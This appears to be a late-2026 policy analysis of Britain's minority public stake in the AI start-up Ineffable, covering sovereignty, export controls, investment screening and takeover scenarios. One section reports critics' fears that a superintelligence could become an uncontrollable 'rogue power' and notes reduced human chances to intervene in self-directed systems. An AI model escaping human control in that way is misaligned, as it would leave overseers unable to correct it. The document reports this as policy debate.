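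Kendall proposed that the government back more British AI companies, and gave Callosum and Ineffable as examples. She also proposed working more closely with other "middle powers", countries that have strong economies and research but cannot match the United States or China alone. She wanted to invest jointly with them in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage, and to cooperate on AI security. Britain already had technology agreements with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, but the only joint project she gave a cost for, on quantum technology with Germany, was worth £6 million, and she announced no joint fund for AI.

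Her case for public investment rests on four claims:

- Dependence on foreign AI gives other countries and companies leverage over Britain.
- Strong British AI companies reduce that dependence.
- Public investment helps such companies to grow.
- The British public gains as a result.

### What ministers mean by sovereignty

Kanishka Narayan had set out a similar definition to MPs in March 2026. He said sovereignty means a state has enough "strategic leverage" over a technology to guarantee access to what it needs. He described a ladder with three rungs. A country first obtains enough of the essentials, such as chips, then buys from several suppliers so that it can bargain, and finally builds the most critical parts at home.

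Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the House of Lords in January, had gone further. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, quotes him as saying that the Sovereign AI Unit's "sole purpose" was to let Britain "access, shape and, where necessary, control" critical AI. Control is a more demanding aim than leverage. If a foreign supplier cut off an AI system that British hospitals used, control would let Britain carry on using a system of its own, whereas with only leverage it would have to threaten to withhold something in return, which might not work in time to protect patients.

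Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned the leverage theory in the same March debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). She described it as the idea that if Britain led the world in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, not Google, but the mistake illustrates a real problem with the theory, because leverage over one company is of little use against another. Britain's best-known work on protein folding also comes from DeepMind, which Google owns.

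When Onwurah asked Narayan whether Britain needed its own large language model, he replied that there was no "binary answer". In July, *Science diplomacy* (2026), a report by her Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called on the government to define technological sovereignty and identify the country's main dependencies. According to Pinsent Masons, ministers had cited national security in resisting a list of the capabilities they wanted. Onwurah told MPs that China and Russia probably knew Britain's weaknesses already, and that British companies needed the list to decide what to build.

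The technology secretary partly answered the committee that week by naming frontier models, chips and compute. This list is more specific than "key national strategic priorities", but it still covers most of the AI industry. Until ministers say which services must keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws, they can count almost any successful British AI company as progress towards sovereignty.

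### The American cut-off of June 2026

Six weeks after Kendall's speech, the US government showed how quickly a country could lose access to foreign AI. On 12 June it ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that it believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The US lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

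Onwurah called the order a "watershed moment" and said it proved that "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Her committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quoted this warning alongside similar advice from the school's own researchers.

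The episode is strong evidence that a foreign government can withdraw an AI system from British users without notice. It is weaker evidence of a government using that power as leverage, because the US made no public demand of Britain and American customers lost the models too. British companies lost the best tools for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older models.

A case from 2025 comes closer to the danger Kendall described. Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. A House of Lords Library briefing on digital sovereignty (2026) describes the case and includes Microsoft's statement that it never stopped serving the court itself. The briefing also cites Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, who was "highly sceptical" that the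 Trump administration would switch off digital services across Britain or Europe. President Trump threatened a tariff when he wanted Britain to drop its tax on large technology companies.

Britain's dependence therefore creates a risk of sudden interruption, even if no one uses it as a threat. A sensible response would be to have alternatives ready for important services.

### Whether a company without a product can help

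A British AI company can reduce Britain's dependence on other countries by replacing a foreign product, or by making something that foreigners need so much that they hesitate to cut Britain off. Ineffable had nothing to sell in 2026, so it could do neither.

The weakness became plain four days after the American order, when peers discussed what Britain should do. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He said that an AI group within the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, was already convinced. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply of the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, that the Sovereign AI Fund had invested "at the model level" in Ineffable and Cosine. Cosine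 had in fact received computing time at the fund's launch. Some of Fable's users might have been able to switch to Cosine's programming agents, which can run without an outside connection, but none could have switched to Ineffable.

The argument for Ineffable is that if its superlearner worked, Britain might be home in the 2030s to a technology that no other country had. In an October 2026 podcast, Silver forecast "strong evidence within a year" and said that Ineffable would "publicly share" the science it develops in simulation, according to FutureSearch (2026). Publication would benefit researchers everywhere, but Britain couldn't use a discovery as leverage once anyone could read it. Any leverage would have to come from what Ineffable didn't publish, such as the trained system.

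The state would also need some power over who could use that system, which a stake of less than 1% does not provide. The American order relied on export controls, which apply to a company because of where it operates and where its technology comes from, regardless of who owns its shares. Britain has its own export controls and could apply them to Ineffable without being a shareholder, provided the company's work was still in the country.

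Ministers have good reason to look for specialities instead of trying to match the largest American companies. By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised a combined $242.6 billion in venture funding, according to Forbes figures cited by the House of Lords Library. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is less than 0.3% of that. A new method that needs less money or different skills might allow a smaller country to compete, and the investment in Ineffable is a bet on such a method.

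### Chips, computers and public contracts

Kendall promised a plan for AI hardware in the April speech and published it on 8 June. She had said that the global market for AI chips was growing by 30% a year and might reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring British companies $50 billion in revenue. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promises over £1.1 billion, and the items in the table add up to £1.118 billion.

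| Spending in the hardware plan | Amount | Possible effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer for the AI Research Resource that combines several kinds of chip | £750 million | more computing under British public control |
| Product development, testing and hardware security | £138 million | helps British designers turn ideas into working chips |
| Training and bursaries | £80 million | addresses an expected shortage of 10,400 workers by 2030 |
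| British Business Bank investment in a new hardware fund | up to £150 million | gives British chip companies more money to grow |

The supercomputer budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million is for the advance market commitment on AI chips, up from £100 million in November 2025. British companies can compete for these contracts, but the plan does not reserve the money for them. Playground Global, an American venture firm, will run the hardware fund and open its first office outside the United States to do so.

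A public supercomputer reduces dependence more directly than shares in a research company. Once the machine is running, a foreign cloud provider can't withdraw it from British scientists. But it will still need chips, and the plan acknowledges that only a few places can make the most advanced ones. British designers such as Fractile and Olix would have to use foreign factories. Onwurah pointed out that an American regulation, the foreign direct product rule, lets Washington restrict advanced chips and AI software outside the US as well. Designing chips at home would strengthen Britain's position in the supply chain, but Britain would still depend on the rest of it.

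Changing what the government buys could have a faster effect. Onwurah gave MPs competition authority figures showing that Amazon has 40% to 50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft about 30%. When a peer asked on 1 June how the Sovereign AI Fund would reduce the public sector's reliance on such companies, Baroness Lloyd said it was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers". Parallel Parliament (2026) also records her saying that the government does not choose or exclude suppliers purely because of their nationality. She expected the fund to develop British companies that could be "one of the options" for government buyers in future.

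Public bodies could also reduce their exposure without buying from British companies. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that countries such as Britain should concentrate on using AI widely and supporting open-source models, according to the House of Lords Library. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer or a foreign government later decides to withdraw it. The hospital would have a less capable system, because open models are some months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open models are also Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko advised against relying on them.

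The government can pursue these policies together, and the bank's £14.8 million investment in Ineffable is only about 1% of the hardware plan. But a working alternative for a hospital or ministry would have been useful in June 2026, whereas Ineffable may have nothing to offer such customers for many years.

### What public money changed at Ineffable

Judging whether public investment helped Ineffable to grow requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Economists call the difference additionality. Suppose a company wants to raise £100 million and private investors have offered £120 million. If the state buys £2 million of the shares, the company still raises £100 million, and private investors put in £2 million less. The state owns a stake but has added nothing to the company's funds. If private investors had offered only £90 million, the state's £2 million would be additional.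 If the state's investment also persuaded a hesitant investor to put in another £8 million, it would have added £10 million in total.

Ineffable looks much more like the company with too many offers. Venture firms competed for a place in its round, and Kahn reported that it was already based in London and seeking venture capital in January 2026, months before the Sovereign AI Fund opened. If the two public investors put in £35 million between them, the upper end of the likely range, other investors supplied almost 96% of the money. Without the state's money, Ineffable would probably have sold the same shares to other investors, and at worst it would have raised about $1.05 billion instead of $1.1 billion.

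The non-financial support for Ineffable is a better argument for ministers than the amount invested. Sovereign AI said it was offering the company supercomputers, visas and the "unique levers of the British state" as well as capital.

Computing time probably matters least. If Ineffable spent half of its £814 million on computing at £2 per GPU hour, it could buy about 200 million hours. The fund's maximum award of a million hours would add 0.5%. That could transform a start-up with £2 million, but not Ineffable, which has an agreement with Google Cloud.

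Fast visas could be more useful, depending on whom the company hires. Kahn found that five of the six senior people the company called cofounders in September came from DeepMind or InstaDeep, both headquartered in London, so some of them may not have needed visa help.

The value of the government's endorsement is harder to estimate. Public backing can reassure customers and investors who know little about a company, but Silver was already famous in his field, and two of the world's best-known venture firms were leading the round. The announcement may have helped the Sovereign AI Fund more than Ineffable. It showed other founders that Silver, who had many possible investors, was willing to have the government as a shareholder, and some of those founders may need public money more than he did.

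The financial return is the government's strongest reason for investing because, as with Wayve, the state can profit even if the company would have raised the money without it. But the same reason would also justify buying any shares that are likely to rise, including American ones. A return can justify the price the state paid without showing that Britain became less dependent on anyone.

A relationship with the founder might also help, since Silver may call the fund when he has a problem that ministers can solve, or warn ministers early about a decision they would dislike. But the government can build such relationships without owning shares. Its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, though Britain had no stake in Anthropic. However, that relationship did not protect British users from the American order.

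Ministers have claimed credit for private investment. In March Narayan told MPs that Nscale, a British data-centre company, had raised a record sum "in part as a result of the Government's support and convening". He may be right, but a fair test would compare supported companies with similar ones that the government did not help, or ask lead investors what they would have done without its support. Such a test is more likely to show that the fund made a difference to a little-known company struggling to complete a small round than to Ineffable.

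### What the public would gain

Kendall promised to "make this technology work for Britain". The public could benefit from Ineffable through profits on the shares, jobs and taxes, or by using what the company invents. The profits would be small compared with the national budget, and jobs and taxes depend on where the company grows. In November 2025 the Lords Science and Technology Committee warned that Britain risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose young companies move abroad and take much of the benefit with them.

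The shares would not help British people use Ineffable's inventions. Neither public investor announced any right for the National Health Service or other public bodies to use the company's system early or at a lower price. If the superlearner helped design a new drug, British patients would benefit as they do from drugs discovered elsewhere, after regulators had approved it and the health service had agreed to pay for it. The government could have asked for early or cheaper access in exchange for computing time, which gives it more bargaining power than its small shareholding does.

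### The objection to funding superintelligence

Some critics do not want Ineffable to succeed because they think humans could not control the system it aims to build. They object to the state helping anyone to build such a system, however small the contribution. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's "singular mission" as making "first contact with superintelligence". Another investor, in Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026), writes about creating intelligence beyond what "all people collectively" could achieve.

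This view has support in Parliament, including in the governing party. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath wants Britain to lead an international pause. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites a coalition of scientists, politicians and religious leaders who want work to stop until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. In the Lords in January, a speaker noted that Demis Hassabis, Silver's former boss, had said he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

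Two campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI, have worked with MPs and peers on the issue. ControlAI drafted a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict the steps leading to it and commit Britain to seeking an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose it in September 2026. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) observed. If this one passed, the state would have money invested in a company whose stated purpose was illegal.

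Supporters of the bill also appeal to sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons, one told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command. On this view, a country that builds a machine it can't control loses more independence than one that buys its AI from abroad.

In her April speech, Kendall responded to calls for a pause in AI development by saying it would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other nations would keep developing the technology and use it to Britain's disadvantage. A minister had given peers much the same answer in January, arguing that Britain would be safest if it were a leader in AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

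Kendall's reply would rebut a proposal for Britain to stop all AI research by itself, but Hunt and ControlAI want an international agreement to halt only the development of superintelligence. A person can support that and still want public investment in AI. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament according to Fortune (2026), asked ministers in June to consider using the Sovereign AI Fund to build a British model. Kendall's point about rival nations does apply to an international agreement, since one without the United States and China would not stop most of the work. But she did not explain why Britain should fund superintelligence while it tries to find out whether such an agreement is possible.

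The government could also say that its money made little difference, because Ineffable would have gone ahead anyway. That is probably true, but it weakens the claim that the state has made Britain more sovereign as much as it weakens the charge that the state has brought superintelligence closer.

A more practical concern is that the state owns shares in Ineffable and is also responsible for protecting the public from it. In December 2025, Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When the state bought its shares, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit belonged to the same department. The institute relies on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to delay a launch. In June a peer asked for a law to give it that power, and Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators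 were best placed to manage the risks in their own sectors. If the institute found a serious danger in Ineffable's system, ministers would have no specific law to stop its release and too few votes as shareholders to block it.

Silver has discussed safety briefly in his research. In their 2025 essay on learning from experience, he and Richard Sutton accepted that people would have fewer chances to intervene in systems that act by themselves for long periods. They also expected some advantages, including the chance to correct a badly chosen reward. Such a system could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and the time that real-world experiments take might limit how fast AI improves.

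Ineffable's plans weaken that last argument, because a system that learns in simulation does not have to wait for real experiments. The company may also try to automate some of its own research. Junhyuk Oh, who runs its reinforcement learning work, has used AI to discover new learning algorithms, and Kahn took his appointment as a sign that Ineffable would do the same to move faster. Ineffable has published no research, so outsiders cannot judge how it intends to keep such a system under human control.

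## What ties Ineffable to Britain, and what could take it abroad

When Sovereign AI announced its investment, it described Ineffable as the work of founders "built and anchored in the UK". A company can keep its headquarters in a country while its inventions, computers or owners are abroad, so the claim is easier to check one part at a time.

| Part of anchoring | Ineffable's position by December 2026 | What would change it |
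|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | an English private company | a new foreign parent company, or a sale of its assets |
| Headquarters | London | a decision by the directors |
| Staff | senior researchers mostly from London-based companies; total number unpublished | hiring abroad, or resignations |
| Ownership of inventions | undisclosed, but probably the English company | a transfer or licence to a company abroad |
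| Location of computing | Google's machines, at an undisclosed site, plus access to British public supercomputers | a new contract |
| Control of the shares | probably David Silver, who lives in Britain | a takeover, or several more funding rounds |

The legal seat is the hardest of these to move and probably the least important. Under English law, Ineffable cannot turn itself into an American company, so it would have to put a new parent above the existing company or sell that company's assets. But a company can keep its legal seat in Britain while doing very little there. CorpSignals lists Ineffable's registered office at an address in Altrincham, near Manchester, that it shares with 1,399 companies, though Ineffable runs its operations from London.

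Under British patent law, an invention that employees make as part of their job normally belongs to their employer. The English company should own what its researchers invent, but a foreign subsidiary might own the work of people it employs abroad. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so nothing Ineffable has filed is likely to appear before May 2027. Its most valuable property may never appear in a patent application, because AI companies tend to keep trained systems and training software secret.

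Silver himself may be the strongest tie. In about June 2026 the register listed one person with significant control, a UK resident with at least 75%. This was evidently Silver, since George Rose had given up significant control in February. The April investors bought about 22% of the company, so Silver could have kept 75% only if he had owned nearly 96% before the round or if his shares carried extra votes. The entry may have been out of date. If it was correct, he could pass any resolution alone, unless the investors had negotiated a veto over it. The register also listed two directors in June, Silver and Rose. Rose left in July, so Silver is the only director unless Ineffable has appointed others since.

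### The Google Cloud agreement

On 16 June 2026 Ineffable chose Google as its "preferred cloud partner", a term that leaves it free to use other suppliers. Google Cloud said Ineffable would have one of the largest groups of Google's A5X machines, which use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Silver said his company had compared suppliers and found Google the best fit for reinforcement learning, which needs chips, memory and networks that can keep up with a constant flow of new training data.

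Nvidia reported that the first of these machines was running for Ineffable by 21 July. Lasse Espeholt, an Ineffable cofounder, said the team was already using it to test the infrastructure for its superlearners. Neither Google nor Nvidia has said where the machine is. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025, but researchers in London can use a machine in Iowa almost as easily as one there.

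The size of the deal is also undisclosed, and FutureSearch found no figure for the number of chips, their electricity use or the contract's value. It estimates that renting enough of the latest chips to use 100 megawatts costs $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year, so Ineffable could spend its whole seed round on computing at that scale in little more than a year. FutureSearch's central forecast is that the company will have about 280 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, after raising much more money in 2027.

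Ineffable also has access to Britain's public supercomputers, but it is unclear how much it uses them. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Ineffable as one of the fund's early recipients "building on UK infrastructure". Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes what four other start-ups are doing on Isambard-AI, but for Ineffable it mentions only the fund's support and a separate engineering project with Nvidia. Ineffable most likely uses the public machines for smaller experiments, if at all, and Google's for its main work.

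Who controls the machines matters more than where they are. If they are in Britain, ministers could more easily protect the site and its power supply. But Google is an American company and the chips are American designs, so the US government could still order Ineffable's access cut off, as the June order did for users of Anthropic's newest models. The agreement also does little to tie Ineffable to London, because the company could move its researchers to California and keep using the same machines.

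### The six additional cofounders

In September 2026 Kahn reported that Ineffable had given six senior recruits the title of cofounder. At least one of them, Espeholt, already had the title in July. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, pointed out that none of the six had founded the company.

| Cofounder | Previous employer | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
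| Chris Apps | Google DeepMind | AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Google DeepMind | AlphaStar |
| Junhyuk Oh | Google DeepMind | led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar |
| Lasse Espeholt | Google DeepMind | MetNet, a weather-forecasting system |
| Alexandre Laterre | InstaDeep | head of research |
| Heather Gorham | Flying Fish, a venture firm in Seattle | investing in start-ups, including Ineffable |

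Neither Kahn nor Constantin says where each of the six works. The six probably work mainly in London, where the company is based. Their earlier jobs are only weak evidence of this, because DeepMind also has offices in other countries and Gorham's old firm is American.

The appointments suggest why Silver might want to stay. Apps, Czarnecki and Oh had worked with him on AlphaStar, and London has many other researchers with similar experience because DeepMind has been there since 2010. A company that moved to California would have to persuade its staff to move too, or compete for replacements with richer employers. InstaDeep is a useful comparison because Kahn still described it as London-based three years after the German company BioNTech bought it in 2023.

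However, this tie could weaken. Start-ups commonly give senior recruits shares that they earn over about four years, which encourages them to stay with the company but not in a particular country. If Ineffable opened a laboratory in San Francisco, a researcher could move there and keep earning the same shares.

### What the public investors can offer or demand

The public investors own less than 1% of Ineffable, so their votes give them little influence over it. They could also influence it through contracts, further investment, and help with computing and visas.

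A contract could do more than a shareholder vote to keep Ineffable in Britain, although the government appears to have obtained no promise about location in April. A later promise that covered only the headquarters would still let Ineffable keep 20 people in London and employ 500 in California. A stronger clause would keep a minimum share of research staff in Britain and require the state's consent before Ineffable transferred its main software to a foreign company. It would also need to set a penalty, because a court usually awards damages for financial loss, and a shareholder would have trouble showing a loss if the move made its shares more valuable.

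Such promises can be enforceable. SoftBank's 2016 commitments on jobs at Arm were binding for five years under the Takeover Code, which governs bids for public companies. The code rarely applies to private companies such as Ineffable, so the state would have to negotiate its own agreement.

The government's best opportunity may come when Ineffable next needs money. The British Business Bank could keep its 0.39% stake by investing about $20 million in a $5 billion round, as much as it paid in April. Blocking special resolutions would require more than 25% of the company, which would cost over $1.27 billion at the April valuation. The entire £500 million Sovereign AI Fund would buy about 13%. The fund couldn't replace private investors either, because at FutureSearch's prices it would pay for only three or four months of the computing that is forecast for 2028.

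The state would have more bargaining power if other investors were losing interest. FutureSearch expects Ineffable to raise more money in 2027 but does not expect a public result until early 2028. If private investors became impatient in between, Ineffable might agree to keep its research in London for ten years in return for £100 million of public money. But the state would then be investing just as better-informed investors were turning the company down.

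Sovereign AI's computing time and visa help come with conditions about location, but these apply only to the work it is supporting and do not bind the company afterwards. Ineffable could train a system on Isambard-AI, copy it to a machine in the United States and continue the work there.

The ten free visas save Ineffable little money relative to its funding. If each saved £10,000, the total would be £100,000, or about 0.01% of the company's seed round. Getting visas quickly is probably more useful to it than the savings. A visa can also give an employee a reason to stay in Britain, because people who want to settle permanently usually have to live there for several years first.

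### How the National Security and Investment Act works

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking a large enough stake in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive parts of the economy, including AI. This applies whether or not the government owns shares in the company. Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of the shares or votes. A smaller purchase also counts if it lets the buyer pass or block any class of resolution. A notifiable purchase completed without approval is legally void.

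Large foreign investments can fall below these thresholds. Nvidia's reported $250 million investment in the April round was for only about 5% of Ineffable, and all the investors in the round together received less than 25%, so none would have needed to notify the government unless it gained unusual voting rights.

It is less certain that a buyer of the whole company would have to notify, though a cautious one would do so anyway. The original regulations cover companies that develop AI for three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. Ineffable plans to start by teaching its system basic physical skills, which might count as robotics, but it does all its work in simulation and has no product to classify.

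The planned rules would fit Ineffable better. In March 2026 the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) said that the AI category would focus on companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves" and exclude most companies that only use AI. Some consultation respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not adopt one. By mid-July ministers had not yet put the new rules before Parliament.

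Ministers could act despite doubts about the category. They can "call in", or examine, any purchase that gives someone control or material influence over a company, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. They can do this up to five years after the purchase, but must act within six months of learning of it. They can also call in the purchase or licensing of assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets. In 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company.

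After a buyer notifies the government of a deal, officials have 30 working days to clear it or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take up to another 30 working days, and ministers can extend it by 45, so the whole process can last about five months, or longer if the buyer agrees. Ministers may then clear the deal, attach conditions, or block it.

The government seldom uses its investment screening powers to block a deal. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), it reviewed 1,220 notifications in the year to March 2026 and cleared 95.6% of them without further examination. It imposed nine final orders, of which one blocked a purchase and eight allowed the deal with conditions. According to the law firm Katten, the conditions ministers have used include limits on transferring intellectual property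 or data.

The Act also limits ministers to measures they reasonably consider necessary and proportionate to protect national security. They could stop a buyer from moving software with military uses to a hostile country, but they could not block a sale on the grounds that Britain would lose jobs, tax revenue or a national champion. If the Act had existed in 2014, ministers would have faced the same difficulty with Google's purchase of DeepMind, because Britain's loss was mostly economic.

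### Leaving without a takeover

The Act is designed for purchases, but a company can leave a country without anyone buying it.

| Event | What the Act allows |
|---|---|
| An American company buys more than 25% of Ineffable | it must notify if Ineffable is in the AI category; ministers can review the purchase in any case |
| Ineffable's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new American parent | the same at present, but the government plans to exempt some reorganisations from notification |
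| Ineffable licenses its software to a foreign company | ministers can review the licence, but no one has to notify them |
| Ineffable hires in California and lets its London staff shrink | there is no purchase for ministers to review |

The second case is the reverse of the "flip" that the Sovereign AI Fund helps start-ups to make. The new parent would own all of Ineffable, and Ineffable's existing shareholders would own the parent in the same proportions as before. KPMG notes that the Act covers reorganisations as well as sales to outsiders. However, Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the government intends to remove the duty to notify certain internal reorganisations. Whether the exemption would cover a new American parent depends on the final wording.

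Ministers could still call in such a change, but they would struggle to show that the same owners had become a threat by swapping one set of shares for another. Their best argument would be that an American parent gave American courts and officials more power over the company's work. Ministers would also keep some power over a later sale of the new parent because the Act can apply to deals outside the UK, according to Dechert.

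A gradual move would be harder to stop, because each step would be an ordinary business decision. Ineffable might open an American office to be near Google's engineers, hire most of its new staff there and, after a few years, move its chief executive. DeepMind's centre of power moved from London to California in August 2026 through a change of job titles, twelve years after Google bought it. Export controls might limit the technology Ineffable could send abroad, but they would not require anyone to keep working in London.

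### State holdings in Intel, US Steel and Mistral

Other governments have obtained very different rights. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had expected to receive as grants. The stake is far larger than Britain's in Ineffable, but it is deliberately passive. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also obtained the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its chip factory business fell below 51%. This makes a sale of the factories more costly for other shareholders but does not forbid it.

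The American government has much more control over US Steel, in which it has no ordinary financial stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for about $15 billion in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", a single share under which US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, take its legal seat abroad or transfer jobs and production out of the country. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

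Washington could demand the golden share because Nippon needed its approval for the purchase. Britain had no such power over Ineffable in April 2026, when the company was choosing among investors and needed no one's permission to sell them shares. Britain does have golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, because it owned both companies and could set the rules before it privatised them.

Later investors might pay less for a start-up with a golden share, because they could not sell the company freely, and a founder with other offers could refuse to issue one. A veto over closing a steelworks protects a plant that is difficult to move, but a veto over closing Ineffable's laboratory would not stop its researchers from resigning.

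France's stake in Mistral, a Paris company that makes language models, is the most similar to Britain's stake in Ineffable. The state investment bank Bpifrance joined Mistral's seed round in 2023 and invested again in 2025, supplying a small part of the money each time. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was the largest investor in the 2025 round, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and took a stake of about 11%. Mistral therefore has a large European shareholder that earns its money from the AI industry, while Ineffable's lead investors are American funds that will eventually want to sell.

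Mistral also has customers who want it to remain European. The French armed forces use its models, and many companies buy from it because they would rather not depend on American suppliers. It still relies on American technology, and in July 2026 it expanded a partnership with Microsoft and ordered thousands more Nvidia chips. But a move to the United States would put off some of Mistral's best customers, a risk Ineffable doesn't face because it has no customers.

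### An American offer for Ineffable

Suppose that in early 2027, before Ineffable has sold any more shares, an American technology company offers $10.2 billion for it, twice the April valuation. Silver is willing to accept because the buyer has far more computing power, and the other large shareholders agree.

The public investors could vote against the sale, but they could not stop it. The articles of association of venture-backed companies usually contain a "drag-along" clause, which obliges small shareholders to sell when a large enough majority accepts an offer. Even without one, the *Companies Act 2006* lets a buyer force the remaining shareholders to sell once it has secured 90% of the shares it bid for. The British Business Bank would receive $40 million for shares that cost it $20 million about a year earlier, but the company it had helped to finance would no longer be British.

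If the state had a contractual veto, it could refuse consent or give it in exchange for promises about the London laboratory. Without a veto, it could only ask for those promises. The buyer might still make some, since it would want a good relationship with the British government, but it would probably choose ones that required little of it.

More public money would probably not change Silver's mind. The state could try to help him stay independent, but the whole Sovereign AI Fund is about 7% of the offer, and much of it is already committed elsewhere. A British or European group of investors might raise enough with the British Business Bank's help, but only if private members supplied most of the money and Silver preferred their offer. Withdrawing computing time and visa help would have almost no effect, because the buyer could easily pay for both.

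The 2021 Act would give ministers their first real power over the sale. Assuming the buyer notified the government, it could not complete the purchase until ministers had decided. Officials would have a strong reason to intervene if Ineffable's technology could find weaknesses in computer networks or design new weapons, but little reason if it had produced only better players of simulated games.

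Even then, ministers would probably attach conditions to a purchase by a company from an allied country rather than block it. They might require the buyer to keep sensitive research in Britain, protect the trained system from theft and get consent before moving it abroad. They might also want guaranteed access for the British security services. But an American parent would also have to obey American law. If the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, the company could face incompatible demands from the two governments.

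The American buyer could avoid much of this by licensing Ineffable's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft paid the American start-up Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, and hired most of its staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. Britain's competition authority decided that it could treat the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it because it did not threaten competition. The buyer could offer Ineffable $2 billion for a licence, and Silver and his researchers jobs in California. Ministers could call in the licence under the 2021 Act, but they could not prevent the researchers from resigning. Notice periods and confidentiality clauses might delay them for some months. The public investors would still own their shares in an English company with its registered office in Altrincham, but the company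 would have hardly any researchers left, despite its large bank balance.

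## The stake within industrial policy since July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Rishi Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier to give science and technology their own seat in the Cabinet. The state did not have to transfer its shares in Ineffable, because the two public investors buy shares through separate companies, British Technology Investments and British Patient Capital. But different ministers are now responsible for the shares, and the policy behind them has moved towards chips, robots and security.

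### Who answers for the shares

The government divided DSIT's work among three departments, according to its fact sheet of 22 July. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. The Department for Business and Trade took science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers under the 2021 Act, moved there from the Cabinet Office. An enlarged culture department took telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service.

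Ministers left the Sovereign AI Unit out of the fact sheet. Its place in government became clearer in September, when the three secretaries of state involved wrote to Parliament's science committee. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department under Jonathan Reynolds would control AI growth, investment and infrastructure. This description fits the unit's work, so Reynolds is probably responsible for the unit. However, the Cabinet Office has jointly issued the fund's investment announcements since July, and Kanishka Narayan, still the AI minister, now serves in both the business department and the prime minister's office.

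| Responsibility | April 2026 | After the break-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Sovereign AI Unit and its shares in Ineffable | DSIT | probably the business department |
| British Business Bank and its shares in Ineffable | Department for Business and Trade | the same department, renamed |
| Examining foreign takeovers | Cabinet Office | business department |
| Testing AI systems for danger | DSIT | Cabinet Office |

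If the unit does belong to the business department, Reynolds is responsible for both public stakes in Ineffable and for the officials who would examine a foreign bid for the company. In April, three ministries shared those responsibilities. Under one department, the fund and the bank could more easily plan together for Ineffable's next funding round, and ministers could consider in advance how they would respond to a buyer.

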